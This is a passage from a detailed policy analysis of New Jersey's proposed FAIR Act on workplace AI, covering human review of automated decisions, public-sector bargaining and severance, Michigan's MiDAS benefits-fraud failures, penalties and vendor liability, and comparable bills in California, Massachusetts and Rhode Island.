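| Exceptions | None in Gelman's summary | Necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or explicit consent |
| Human involvement | Before the decision, and again on appeal | On request, where a contract or consent exception applies |

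The biggest practical difference between the EU and New Jersey rules is in the exceptions. An EU company might be able to reject applicants automatically if it could show that this was necessary to handle a huge number of applications, and if applicants could ask for a person to look again. New Jersey's rule would require a person from the start. The EU exception for consent is of limited use to employers because European regulators doubt that workers can freely refuse an employer's request.

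European judges have also had to decide how much human involvement is enough. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over suspected fraud. Uber said its employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic. The decision isn't binding in New Jersey, but a court there could ask the same question about the manager with 200 dismissals, and look at what the manager did in those 18 seconds rather than whose name is on the letter.

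## Public jobs and public benefits

The FAIR Act has extra rules for government, both as an employer and as a provider of benefits. A public employer would have to bargain with unions over AI that is likely to eliminate jobs, and compensate the workers the AI displaces. An agency that provides benefits such as unemployment insurance would have to protect people from bad automated decisions.

The bill singles out public employers partly because federal law governs bargaining at most private companies but leaves states free to set the rules for their own workers. *Regulating AI in the Workplace*, from Harvard's Center for Labor and a Just Economy, sets out ways for states to regulate workplace AI without conflicting with that law. The bill covers benefits for a more practical reason: someone refused unemployment benefits can't apply to another agency the way a rejected job applicant can try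 another employer. The state can also demand repayment of past benefits and take the money from a tax refund.

### Bargaining before the software arrives

According to Gelman, sections 11 to 13 would make public employers' AI deployments a mandatory subject of bargaining if they are likely to reduce employment. An employer must negotiate in good faith over a mandatory subject before it acts, but can refuse to discuss a permissive one. *Non-Imposition of Contract Terms*, a New Jersey State AFL-CIO note on an earlier bill, explains that permissive subjects enter a contract only if management agrees, and that a union can't take a local government to arbitration for refusing. The New Jersey Legislature replaced "mandatory" with "permissive" when it amended an earlier bill on public-sector negotiations.

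The bill would probably change the law considerably. In *Local 195 v. State* (1982), the New Jersey Supreme Court held that public employers don't have to negotiate over a decision to contract out work, because that is a matter of government policy. A court would probably treat a decision to automate work the same way unless the Legislature said otherwise.

Suppose a county has 40 clerks who process benefit applications, and it wants software that reads pay stubs and fills in the forms. Under the bill, the union could ask for a slower rollout, or for the county to move some clerks to checking the software's work. The county would have to consider these proposals seriously, but a duty to bargain doesn't normally require it to agree. Gelman's summary doesn't cover what happens if the talks fail. The union would have something close to a veto if the county had to wait for an agreement. But if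 the county could go ahead after a deadlock, it might attend a few meetings and then carry out its original plan unchanged.

### When the duty to bargain would apply

Gelman describes the trigger as any deployment "likely to reduce employment", while Brodner describes it as technology likely to cause "significant job losses". Smaller job cuts might meet Gelman's description but not Brodner's.

| County's plan for its 40 clerks | Gelman's wording | Brodner's wording |
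|---|---|---|
| Dismiss 12 | Bargaining required | Bargaining probably required |
| Dismiss 2 | Bargaining required | Doubtful |
| Leave 9 jobs empty as clerks quit or retire | Bargaining probably required | Doubtful |
| Keep all 40 and clear a backlog | No bargaining | No bargaining |

The last plan is the easiest to abuse. The county could promise to keep everyone, install the software without bargaining, and dismiss 12 clerks two years later, when the backlog was gone. It could then argue that job losses had not been likely when it made the decision. The union's best evidence against this might be the vendor's sales proposal. If the vendor had promised to save the county 12 salaries, the county would struggle to argue that job losses had been unlikely.

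### What displaced workers would receive

Public employees who lose their jobs to AI would get at least one year of severance and health coverage, or two years if they had worked there for five years or more. Gelman's summary doesn't define severance, but the natural reading is full pay. On that reading, an employee earning $70,000 a year would receive at least $70,000 after three years' service, or $140,000 after six.

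Workers in private companies get far less. New Jersey requires employers that lay off 50 or more people to give them a week's pay for each year of service (Bloomberg Law, *Severance Pay Required in New Jersey Mass Layoffs Law*). The rule covers employers with at least 100 employees (Burd and Abrams, *NJ On the Verge of Requiring Severance Benefits for Employees*). A week's pay on a $70,000 salary is about $1,346.

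| Years of service | FAIR Act, public employee | Mass-layoff law, private employee |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $70,000 | $4,038 |
| 6 | $140,000 | $8,077 |
| 25 | $140,000 | $33,654 |

The FAIR Act amounts are minimums, so a union could negotiate for more. The amounts double when an employee reaches five years of service, so an employee dismissed a week before their fifth anniversary would get $70,000 less than one dismissed a week after it. A county choosing between two clerks would therefore have a reason to dismiss the newer one first, or to dismiss a clerk before they reach five years. A formula that added a few months' pay for each year of service would avoid this jump.

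The campaign's website, FAIR Act NJ, says displaced public workers would also be offered retraining. Gelman mentions only severance and health coverage, so it is unclear who would pay for the retraining, how long it would last or whether a job would follow. For a clerk in their fifties, a guaranteed interview for another county job might help more than a course.

### Whether the guarantee is worth its cost

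The best argument for the guarantee is that it makes the government account for a cost it could otherwise leave to its workers. A clerk who has spent six years learning the rules of one benefit program has skills that few other employers need, and may take months to find work at similar pay. If the software saves money, the county can afford to share some of the savings with the workers it replaced. The guarantee might even speed up automation, because clerks who know they won't be left with nothing have less reason to hide which parts of their work a computer could do.

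The objection is that the payments are large enough to stop useful projects. Suppose each clerk costs the county $90,000 a year ($70,000 in pay and $20,000 in health coverage) and the software costs $30,000 a year for each job it replaces. The county would save $60,000 a year per job, so it would need three years to recover the $180,000 guarantee for a clerk with six years' service. The guarantees for 12 such clerks would cost $2.16 million.

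A project like this would still be worthwhile if the software lasted ten years, although a county that has to balance its budget every year might struggle to pay for it. But if the software cost $70,000 a year per job, the county would save only $20,000 a year and need nine years to break even, so it would probably drop the project. The clerk would keep the job, and taxpayers would lose a small saving. That loss seems tolerable in any one office, but the losses would add up across a state government, especially if software keeps getting cheaper and better.

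Governments could avoid much of the cost by waiting for workers to leave. If 8% of the county's clerks leave each year, about nine of the 40 jobs will be empty after three years, and the county could eliminate them without displacing anyone. It would owe no severance, though it might still have to bargain because employment would fall. The guarantee would therefore mostly slow automation and push governments toward uses that don't require dismissals, such as clearing a backlog.

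The bill may also be unfair to other workers. A private-sector clerk who loses the same job to the same software might get three weeks' pay, and would help to pay for the public clerk's full year through taxes. Supporters can answer that the state should set an example as an employer, or that the private minimum is too low. It is harder to defend treating public workers differently depending on why they lost their jobs. A clerk whom the county dismisses because tax revenue fell would not qualify, despite having the same rent to pay.

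A dismissed worker could therefore receive up to $140,000 more if AI was the cause. If the county installed the software and lost revenue in the same year, it would have a strong reason to blame the budget. Private companies currently have no such incentive. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports figures from Challenger, Gray and Christmas, which tracks layoffs. Employers cited AI for 142,393 job cuts in the United States from January to November 2026, 21% of the total, compared with 54,694 in the same period of 2025. These numbers depend on the reasons employers give, and some may prefer to blame AI rather than poor sales. The FAIR Act would give public employers the opposite incentive, so legislators would need to define when AI counts as the cause of a dismissal.

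Another New Jersey bill would ban AI outright from replacing public school employees by requiring those employees to be human, according to News 12 New Jersey's *NJ bill would prohibit AI from replacing teachers in public school classrooms* (2026). The FAIR Act is more flexible, since it would let a government automate a job if the savings cover the compensation.

### Protection for people who claim benefits

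The FAIR Act would also restrict the use of automated systems to decide who is eligible for public benefits and services. Brodner reports that people affected by these decisions would get protections "similar" to those for workers, such as human oversight and a right to appeal. Neither Brodner nor Gelman describes these protections in detail.

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it cuts off their payments, so a right to appeal would not be new. The more important addition would be to involve a person before the decision, as in the bill's rule for hiring and firing.

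How much staff time this would take depends on whether it applies to approvals. If the county's software handled 1,000 applications a month, approved 800 and recommended refusing 200, spending 15 minutes checking each application would take 250 hours a month. Checking only the refusals would take 50. Hardly anyone needs protection from an approval, and a family waiting for food aid would be worse off if a clerk had to confirm a clear approval first. The state does have an interest in catching wrongful approvals, but it could do that by checking a sample.

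### Michigan's fraud system

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which searched for people who had collected benefits while earning wages they had not reported. Until August 2015, the system could accuse someone of fraud, find them guilty and start collecting the money without any employee looking at the case.

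One of its methods was to spread wages evenly over a calendar quarter. A worker might earn $1,300 a week for the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, lose the job, and honestly claim $300 a week for the other seven.

1. The employer reported total wages of $7,800 for the quarter.
2. MiDAS divided this by 13 and assumed that the worker had earned $600 in every week.
3. The worker had reported no earnings during the seven weeks on benefits, so the system flagged $600 of hidden income in each of them.
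4. The agency sent a questionnaire, often only to an online account that the worker no longer used, and allowed ten days for an answer.
5. If no answer came, the system recorded a finding of fraud.

The worker then owed the $2,100 in benefits plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, or as much as $10,500 in total before interest. The state could take the money from wages and tax refunds. People had a right to appeal, but many learned of the accusation only when the state started collecting, after the appeal deadline had passed.

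The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings and published the results in 2017.

| How the agency reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Share that were wrong | Approximate number wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,000 |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 10,000 |

About 44,000 findings were therefore wrong, although they probably involved somewhat fewer people, because one person could have several. When employees took part, the error rate was 44%, about half the rate without them. That is some evidence for the FAIR Act's approach, but the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, and 44% is still a terrible error rate for fraud accusations.

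Michigan settled a federal lawsuit in early 2017 by agreeing to review past fraud findings and to stop letting the computer decide fraud cases alone. By August, it had refunded about $21 million. A separate class action, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, sought compensation for people whose money the state had taken. Michigan argued that they couldn't sue it for damages under the state constitution. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in July 2022 that they could, and the state agreed to pay $20 million that October, seven years after the case began.

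### Whether New Jersey's bill would prevent a repeat

MiDAS followed fixed rules and was not AI in the current sense. The FAIR Act would probably cover a similar system, because the bill is not limited to AI. But if the benefits rules copied section 9's reference to "AI outputs", an agency could argue that the rules did not cover a formula that divides wages by 13.

As with dismissals, human review would help only if the reviewer looked beyond the system's output, in this case to the date the job ended. An independent assessment before launch would be a better safeguard. A trial on a few hundred old cases would almost certainly have shown that MiDAS accused people of working after they had lost their jobs. But Brodner mentions assessments only for workplace systems, so it is unclear whether benefits systems would need them.

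Another pending New Jersey bill, *NJ S4239* (2026), would create a regulator, the Office of Algorithmic Civil Rights, to prevent discrimination by algorithms. Its definition of high-risk systems includes "semi-automated" ones that may affect access to public benefits. An office like this could look for patterns across thousands of cases. But MiDAS could have passed a discrimination test if it had accused every group of people equally often.

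New Jersey will soon have more of these decisions to make. The *NJ Assembly Dems Newsletter* (2026) says that a new state law will help more than two million residents keep their health coverage or food aid by making it easier to comply with new federal work requirements. Not all of them will have to prove that they work, but an error that affected 1% of two million people would harm 20,000. A system that checks monthly work against quarterly wage records could also repeat Michigan's mistake, because it would have to guess how the wages were spread over the quarter.

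Correcting such errors takes staff. Michigan reportedly cut its unemployment agency's workforce by about a third around the time MiDAS started, leaving fewer workers to answer calls from people it accused. If a New Jersey agency planned similar cuts, its workers' union could use the bargaining the FAIR Act requires to argue for keeping enough clerks to review refusals and hear appeals.

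## Penalties, lawsuits and vendor liability

An employer that broke the FAIR Act's rules could face criminal prosecution, a penalty from the state labor commissioner or a lawsuit by its workers. Gelman writes that these provisions have "real teeth", which is true mainly of the lawsuits.

### Prosecution and administrative penalties

Section 18 would make a knowing and willful violation a disorderly persons offense, the New Jersey category for minor offenses such as petty shoplifting. The fine for a first violation would be $1,000 to $5,000 per affected employee. Municipal courts usually hear these cases without a jury. Under the state's criminal code, they can ordinarily jail an offender for up to six months, though Gelman mentions only the fines.

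A prosecutor would have to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the employer knew what it was doing. If the warehouse's personnel office forgot to announce a new quota, the case would fail. If a manager had written in an email that pickers must not learn the quota because they would slow down to it, the case would be strong, but few employers leave evidence like that. Prosecutors also have assaults and burglaries to prosecute, so they would probably bring few of these cases.

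The criminal provision may not survive the Legislature. An earlier version of the state's 2022 law on tracking devices in vehicles made the first two violations a disorderly persons offense and later ones a more serious crime. The markup in the New Jersey Legislature's *P.L. 2021, Chapter 449* (2022) shows that legislators removed the criminal penalties on Governor Murphy's recommendation, leaving only civil ones.

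The labor commissioner could impose administrative penalties under the FAIR Act without a criminal case, but Gelman's summary doesn't give the amounts. These penalties suit violations that cost nobody any money, such as failing to file an assessment in the public registry. The commissioner would need enough inspectors to find such violations, which was a weak point of New York City's hiring law.

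Earlier New Jersey bills left enforcement entirely to the state. Resnick Law Group's *New Jersey Bills Would Regulate the Use of AI in Employment Decisions* describes two bills on hiring software with civil fines of $500 to $1,500, payable to the state, and no right for applicants to sue. Fines of that size might not deter a large employer.

### What workers could win in court

Section 19 would let workers sue for reinstatement, back pay and liquidated damages of up to 200%. A court could also order the employer to pay the workers' legal fees, punitive damages and civil fines of up to $10,000 per person for a first violation. One worker could also bring a representative action on behalf of others in a similar position.

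Liquidated damages are added to the actual loss, and the worker doesn't have to prove them. A picker who goes 15 weeks without pay may miss rent, run up credit card interest and sell a car for less than it is worth. Proving each loss would take months, so a statute can set a formula instead. Gelman doesn't specify the base for the 200%, but it is most likely lost pay, because New Jersey's wage law, which legislators strengthened in 2019, allows up to 200% of the wages owed.

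Attorney's fees may matter as much as the damages. Few lawyers would take a $12,000 claim that needs $60,000 of work if their pay had to come out of the award. Small claims become worth bringing if the employer has to pay a winning worker's lawyer. Representative actions also help, because the same evidence about a quota can support the claims of everyone who missed it.

It is unclear whether a worker would have to finish the employer's internal appeal before suing. Such a requirement would give the employer a chance to correct an obvious mistake cheaply, but without a deadline for the appeal, it could also keep the worker out of court for months.

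### Forty dismissals over a secret quota

Suppose a warehouse dismisses 40 pickers for missing a quota it never disclosed, which the bill would forbid. Each earned $800 a week and was out of work for 15 weeks, so each lost $12,000.

| | Per worker | 40 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Back pay | $12,000 | $480,000 |
| Liquidated damages, at 200% of lost pay | up to $24,000 | up to $960,000 |
| Civil fines, first violation | up to $10,000 | up to $400,000 |
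| Criminal fines, if the violation was knowing and willful | $1,000 to $5,000 | $40,000 to $200,000 |

If a court could combine all four at their maximums, the warehouse would owe $2.04 million, before attorney's fees, administrative penalties and punitive damages. Liquidated damages would almost certainly be added to back pay, as they are in wage cases. It is less certain that the other remedies could be combined. Gelman lists the remedies together without saying that a worker must choose among them, but the civil fines, criminal fines and punitive damages would all punish the same conduct, and a judge might be reluctant to impose each in full.

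Gelman's summary also doesn't specify who would receive the civil fines. Fines normally go to the state, but these appear among the remedies in a private lawsuit. California's Private Attorneys General Act lets workers sue for penalties on the state's behalf. Since a 2024 reform, the state generally gets 65% of the money and the workers get 35%. Under that split, New Jersey would get $260,000 of the $400,000 and the pickers would get $140,000, or $3,500 each.

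Punitive damages could be larger than everything else. New Jersey generally limits them to $350,000 or five times the compensatory damages, whichever is greater. If that limit applied here and only the back pay counted as compensatory, the maximum would be $2.4 million. But the pickers would need clear and convincing evidence of malice or willful disregard for their rights, so a mistake wouldn't be enough.

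The warehouse's best defense would be that the same pickers would have missed the quota and lost their jobs four weeks later even if it had been announced. If a court agreed, each picker might recover only $3,200 in back pay, and the maximum for liquidated damages would fall to $6,400. The pickers could reply that they would have worked faster if they had known the target. Even if the warehouse reinstated all 40, it could then announce the quota and lawfully dismiss those who kept missing it, as long as the quota was safe and the warehouse followed the bill's other rules.

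### Waivers, arbitration and the starting date

Section 17 would void any waiver of the bill's rights. A picker who signed away the right to see the scanner data on the first day of work would still have that right. Read literally, the ban might also cover settlements, in which a worker drops a claim in exchange for money. That would hurt workers too, since an employer has little reason to pay for a promise it can't enforce. Courts often distinguish between giving up future rights and settling an existing dispute, but an explicit exception for settlements would be safer.

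A harder problem is arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the dispute instead of a court. In a 2018 study for the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the unions, Alexander Colvin estimated that more than half of nonunion private-sector US workers had to take legal claims against their employers to arbitration. The US Supreme Court ruled the same year, in *Epic Systems v. Lewis*, that employers can require workers to arbitrate their claims individually. The 40 pickers might then need 40 separate cases, and many would give up.

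Section 17's ban on waivers probably can't protect most workers from arbitration agreements that stop them from going to court together. New Jersey passed a similar ban on waivers of discrimination rights in 2019, and in 2022 a state appeals court held in *Antonucci v. Curvature Newco* that federal arbitration law overrides it. The federal law exempts workers in interstate transportation, including some warehouse workers, so the ban could still help them. Arbitration agreements also don't bind the labor commissioner or a prosecutor, who never signed them. For workers who can't go to court together, the commissioner may therefore be more useful than the right to sue.

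None of these remedies would be available until 18 months after enactment. A warehouse picker dismissed over a secret quota in the 17th month would normally have no claim under the law. The delay would give employers time to arrange assessments and the labor department time to build the registry. But Gelman's summary doesn't specify whether systems already in use would need an assessment by the starting date. If they did, thousands of employers might seek assessors in the same few months.

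### When the vendor has to pay

Section 20 would make vendors jointly liable with the employers that use their tools, so workers could probably collect the full amount from either company, as they could after a data breach. If the pickers won $1.44 million in back pay and liquidated damages, and the warehouse went bankrupt after paying $300,000, the vendor would owe the remaining $1.14 million.

Section 20 would be a large change for employers and vendors. Under New Jersey's existing discrimination law, the employer is the obvious company to sue, and the vendor's contract may limit what it owes the employer. Under the bill, that contract could still divide the loss between the two companies, but it couldn't stop workers from collecting from the vendor.

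It is fair to make a vendor pay if its program rejects women for playing field hockey, because the vendor built the program and the employer may have no way to examine it. The secret quota is different because the vendor supplied software that counts scans, but the warehouse decided not to announce the target. Gelman mentions no requirement that the vendor be at fault. Without one, the vendor could owe $1.14 million because its customer failed to post a notice.

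The vendor and the warehouse would want different contract terms. The vendor would ask the warehouse to promise to disclose every quota and to reimburse the vendor if it didn't. The vendor might also design the software so that a manager can't switch on the ranking until pickers have seen their target on the scanner, which would prevent violations more reliably than the threat of fines. The warehouse would ask for access to test results, warning of updates, and reimbursement if the program turned out to discriminate. It would also want the vendor to carry insurance, since a vendor with no money couldn't pay the reimbursement it had promised.

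The cost would fall hardest on small vendors. A vendor that charges each customer $20,000 a year would need 72 years of fees from a single warehouse to cover a $1.44 million judgment. Some would raise prices or stop selling in New Jersey, leaving the market to larger companies. Legislators could reduce this problem by making vendors liable only for defects in their products and for violations they knew about or encouraged, which would still protect workers whose employers go bankrupt.

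Section 20 would also need a clear definition of a vendor. If a supervisor asks a general-purpose chatbot whether to discipline a warehouse picker, the company that supplies the chatbot has no contract with the warehouse about employment decisions and may not know about the conversation. Holding that company liable for any resulting discipline would make little sense unless it marketed the chatbot for such decisions.

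### *Mobley v. Workday*

Existing law may make some vendors liable. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring software and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday itself in federal court in California, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability.

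Workday argued that it was not the employer and that its customers made the hiring decisions. But federal discrimination laws also cover an employer's "agents". In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could be an agent, because Mobley claimed that employers had delegated the traditional job of rejecting candidates to its software. A company that merely supplied a spreadsheet would not be an agent, even if an employer used the spreadsheet to discriminate.

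In May 2025, Lin let the age claim proceed as a nationwide collective action, which applicants aged 40 and over could ask to join. Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period at issue. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated. *Guidance For Employers on Algorithmic Discrimination in New Jersey*, a law firm's article from May 2026, described the case as ongoing.

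Lin's reasoning fits software that filters applicants much better than software that measures workers. The vendor whose program leaves 950 applications unread has arguably taken over part of the recruiter's job, but the vendor whose scanners count items probably hasn't taken over part of the supervisor's, at least if the supervisor decides what to do about the count. The case also concerns only discrimination, so it wouldn't help a picker with an undisclosed quota, and a federal trial court's ruling in California doesn't bind New Jersey's courts. The FAIR Act would make vendors liable whether or not they were agents, and for a much wider range of violations.

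### Do private lawsuits deter employers or reward technicalities?

The argument for private lawsuits is that employers have little reason to obey a law that nobody enforces. A government agency can investigate only a few workplaces, while workers are present in all of them. High damages also make up for violations that never reach a court. If one in three wronged warehouse pickers sued and each won three times their loss, the warehouse would pay about as much as if it had compensated everyone. Back pay plus liquidated damages of 200% equals three times the loss. The proposed federal No Robot Bosses Act would similarly let workers and unions sue for up to treble damages, according to Resnick Law Group's *Bill Pending in U.S. Senate Would Restrict Employers’ Use of AI*.

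The objection is that lawyers would look for paperwork mistakes that hurt nobody. Suppose a warehouse tells its 200 pickers about a new scanner 55 days in advance instead of 60. No one has lost pay, so the warehouse owes no back pay, and no liquidated damages if those depend on back pay. But civil fines of up to $10,000 per person could reach $2 million. A judge would be unlikely to award that much for notice given five days late, but the warehouse might pay a large settlement to avoid the risk.

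Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to get written consent before collecting fingerprints or face scans. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. In 2019, the Illinois Supreme Court held that people can sue without showing any harm beyond the violation itself. Many of the lawsuits that followed were against ordinary employers whose workers clocked in with a fingerprint.

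In February 2023, the court ruled in *Cothron v. White Castle* that every scan is a separate violation. A worker who clocks in and out once a day for 250 days makes 500 scans, which would mean $500,000 in damages at the lower rate. White Castle, a hamburger chain, estimated that it could owe 9,500 workers more than $17 billion. It later settled for about $9.4 million, or roughly $1,000 per worker before lawyers' fees. The Illinois legislature changed the law in August 2024 so that a person can recover only once for repeated scans by the same company using the same method. The worker with 500 scans could then get $1,000, or $5,000 if the violation was reckless or intentional.

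The Illinois law also changed what companies do. Clearview AI, which built a face recognition database from photographs online, agreed in a 2022 settlement to stop offering it to most private companies anywhere in the country. Texas has a similar law, but only its attorney general can enforce it. The state passed the law in 2009 and didn't bring its first case until 2022, against Meta. Meta settled for $1.4 billion, so a state can win large sums by enforcing such a law, but companies had little reason to expect enforcement during the 13 years before that case.

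Workers in Illinois have sued both employers and vendors. Kronos, which supplied fingerprint time clocks, paid $15.3 million to settle a case brought by its customers' workers. BNSF, a railroad, lost a jury trial over truck drivers' fingerprints even though a contractor had collected them at the railroad's gates. The verdict was $228 million, or $5,000 for each of 45,600 drivers. The judge then ordered a new trial on damages because the amount was discretionary, and BNSF settled for $75 million.

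The FAIR Act seems to avoid the worst feature of the old Illinois law because it sets fines per person. But the $10,000 maximum applies to a "first violation", which implies a different amount for later ones, and Gelman's summary doesn't specify when a second violation begins. If a warehouse films its break room for a month, it might have committed one violation or 30. Legislators could settle this by treating continuous use of the same system as a single violation until a court or the commissioner orders the employer to stop. They could also give employers a short period to correct a late or incomplete notice if no worker lost pay because of it, while keeping full damages for workers who lost their jobs.

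## Similar laws in other states and the reach of federal law

California enacted four workplace AI laws on 30 September 2026, each much narrower than New Jersey's FAIR Act. The bill closest in scope is Massachusetts's *An Act fostering artificial intelligence responsibility* (2025), S35 in the Senate and H77 in the House. Its title also shortens to FAIR Act. Two Rhode Island bills from 2026, H7767 and S2499, contain much of the same text.

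| | Limits on monitoring | Human decision | Can workers sue? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey FAIR Act | None off duty, on leave or on breaks | No decision based "exclusively or determinatively" on AI outputs | Yes | In committee |
| California's 2026 laws | None in bathrooms; no AI that infers emotions or collects neural data | A person must corroborate discipline or dismissal based primarily on software | No direct right | Enacted |
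| Massachusetts S35 | Only for listed purposes; none off duty | No primary reliance on software for hiring, promotion, pay, discipline or dismissal | Yes | Not enacted |
| Rhode Island H7767 | Nearly the same as S35 | No primary reliance on monitoring data for the same decisions | No right stated | Apparently not enacted |
| Rhode Island S2499 | None | Same as H7767 | No right stated | Apparently not enacted |

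The Massachusetts bill had not passed by 30 September, when the head of the state's AFL-CIO called for Massachusetts to act too, in a statement published by the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026). The bill will lapse when the session ends in early January 2027. A press release from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026), described California's rule on human oversight as the first of its kind in the country. This suggests that the Rhode Island bills had not passed, since they would have taken effect immediately.

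### California's first attempt

McNerney, a California Democrat, needed two attempts to pass that rule. The first was SB 7, the No Robo Bosses Act. The bill McNerney proposed in early 2025 would have barred employers from relying solely on software for hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal, according to StateScoop's *California 'No Robo Bosses Act' would bar AI from making personnel decisions*. The version that passed that September limited this ban to discipline and dismissal, but it also required written notice to employees and job applicants about the use of automated systems in employment decisions.

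Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed the bill on 13 October 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline*, 2025). He shared the concern that unregulated systems could harm workers, but called the restrictions too broad. The National Law Review quotes his objection to "unfocused notification requirements" for businesses using "even the most innocuous tools". California's privacy agency had just finalized its own rules on automated decisions, and Newsom wanted to see how well they worked first. Fisher Phillips' *California Governor Vetoes No Robo Bosses Act* reports an estimate that the bill would have cost employers more than $1 billion, which came from industry groups rather than the veto message.

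Newsom's objection to the notices would apply at least as strongly to the FAIR Act, which would require 60 days' notice and an independent assessment. Depending on how the bill defines covered systems, a warehouse might need both for a program that only assigns shifts. The point about overlapping rules is weaker in New Jersey because the state's consumer privacy law doesn't apply to employment.

The California Senate let the veto stand on 2 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Employment*. McNerney had already introduced a replacement, SB 947. *California SB 947 No Robo Bosses Act*, an article by the law firm Crowell, presents the new bill as an answer to Newsom's concerns. The bill requires notice only after an employer has relied primarily on software to discipline or dismiss someone.

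### What California enacted

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947 and three other bills on 30 September 2026. The state Chamber of Commerce had opposed two of them, SB 947 and SB 951, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

Legislators narrowed all four bills before they passed. The bill-tracking service GovBuddy still shows summaries of earlier versions above the final texts, for example on its pages *AB 1883* (2026) and *SB 951* (2026).

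| Bill | In an earlier version | In the signed law |
|---|---|---|
| SB 947, automated decisions | Workers could sue, and could get a copy of 12 months of their data | State and local officials enforce the law, and employees get a description of their data |
| AB 1331, surveillance | Covered break rooms, locker rooms and off-duty hours | Covers bathrooms |
| AB 1883, surveillance using AI | Also restricted facial recognition and analysis of how people walk | Covers emotions and neural data |
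| SB 951, layoffs caused by AI | 90 days' notice when technology displaced as few as 25 workers | Extra details in the existing 60-day notices of mass layoffs |

SB 947 takes effect on 1 July 2027. An employer that relies primarily on software to dismiss someone must have a person corroborate the result, and must disregard it if that person can't corroborate it or finds it misleading. The employee gets a separate written notice and can ask for a description of their data.

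These rules might not protect the picker whose scanner logged a broken conveyor belt as idle time. The version that the California Legislature passed lets the reviewer rely on "data that was collected or used to produce" the software's output and makes other evidence optional. A manager could therefore look up the 950 scans, confirm the rate of 95 items an hour and dismiss the picker without asking about the gap. New Jersey legislators could avoid this weakness by requiring the reviewer to check at least one source that the software didn't use.

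SB 947 has a better rule on proof, which New Jersey could copy. Once someone shows that an employer used an automated system to make a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the law. In the case of the manager who approved 200 dismissals in an hour, the warehouse would have to explain what the manager did in the 18 seconds spent on each one. Gelman's summary of the FAIR Act includes no such rule, so a New Jersey worker might have to prove how the manager made the decision.

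The California law doesn't cover hiring, so it wouldn't help the 950 applicants whose applications nobody read. Its penalties are also much smaller. If a warehouse dismissed 40 employees without human review, and each dismissal counted as one violation, the civil penalties would be $20,000. Under the FAIR Act, civil fines could reach $400,000, and the workers could also sue for lost pay.

California legislators removed workers' right to sue from SB 947, as successive summaries by the California Legislature show. They also removed it from AB 1883 in the Senate Appropriations Committee, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*. Workers may still be able to seek penalties under the state's Private Attorneys General Act, which covers much of the Labor Code, but those penalties would not replace their lost wages. If New Jersey's sponsors accepted a similar compromise,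 the FAIR Act would lose its strongest means of enforcement.

A California union can waive SB 947 in a contract that protects workers from management by algorithm in some other way. Section 17 of the FAIR Act voids waivers, so a New Jersey union does not seem able to do the same.

The monitoring laws cover little of what the FAIR Act would cover. Under AB 1331, a California warehouse picker can usually leave a scanner outside the bathroom, but the law doesn't stop the employer from filming the break room or tracking a company van all weekend. AB 1883 would stop a call center from using AI to judge whether an agent sounds angry. A truck camera that detects closing eyes would probably remain legal, since drowsiness isn't clearly an emotional state and AB 1883 allows tools that ensure safety.

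When AI causes a mass layoff, SB 951 requires employers to identify the jobs and tasks that AI is replacing, but it doesn't require severance. In this respect it is closer to Senator Zwicker's separate bill on AI job cuts, S4458, than to the FAIR Act.

In *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026), Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center calls the laws "a breakthrough moment in tech policy" but says there is much more to do.

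### The Massachusetts and Rhode Island bills

The FAIR Act mostly lists what employers may not monitor. The Massachusetts bill would forbid all electronic monitoring unless it served one of six purposes, such as safety, payroll or the "periodic assessment" of performance. The employer would also have to get written consent, choose the least invasive method and monitor as few workers as possible. The bill defines periodic assessment as covering at least a full day, so a warehouse could judge a picker's daily total but would need another justification for ranking pickers every hour.

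The Massachusetts text also settles several cases that are uncertain in New Jersey:

- An employer could not film or record the workplace in an employee's home, so a remote worker's webcam could not stay on all day. Software that recorded only activity on the laptop might still be legal.
- Cameras could not film break rooms or cafeterias. The bill doesn't clearly forbid a security camera above a loading dock where someone happens to eat lunch.
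- If an assessment found that a hiring program had a disparate impact, the employer would have to stop using it until it had taken steps to fix the problem. If the employer disputed the finding, it would also have to explain in writing why its method was the least discriminatory.
- Employers could not punish workers on the basis of continuous time-tracking data except for "egregious misconduct". Adding two late files to a dismissal letter would probably not get around this rule, as it might under New Jersey's ban on relying "solely" on such data.

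Under the Massachusetts bill, workers could sue for damages and fees, as they could under the FAIR Act. The Massachusetts bill goes further by making company officers and responsible managers personally liable. It would also bar state agencies from using automated systems to deliver public assistance unless another law specifically allowed it, which is stricter than the safeguards Brodner describes in the FAIR Act.

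H7767, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Labor and Labor Relations* (2026), copies most of the monitoring rules almost word for word, but small differences change their effect. The Massachusetts ban covers workers who are off duty "and" not performing work-related tasks, while the Rhode Island version uses "or". Read literally, the Rhode Island version would forbid a warehouse from monitoring a picker who was on duty but waiting for someone to fix a conveyor belt.

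The timing of notices differs too. When monitoring data contributed to a dismissal, the Massachusetts bill would require the employer to tell the worker at least 30 days before the dismissal took effect, giving a picker a month to challenge a mistake while still being paid. Rhode Island's H7767 would allow notice up to 30 days after the decision, so a picker might learn about the data only after losing the job.

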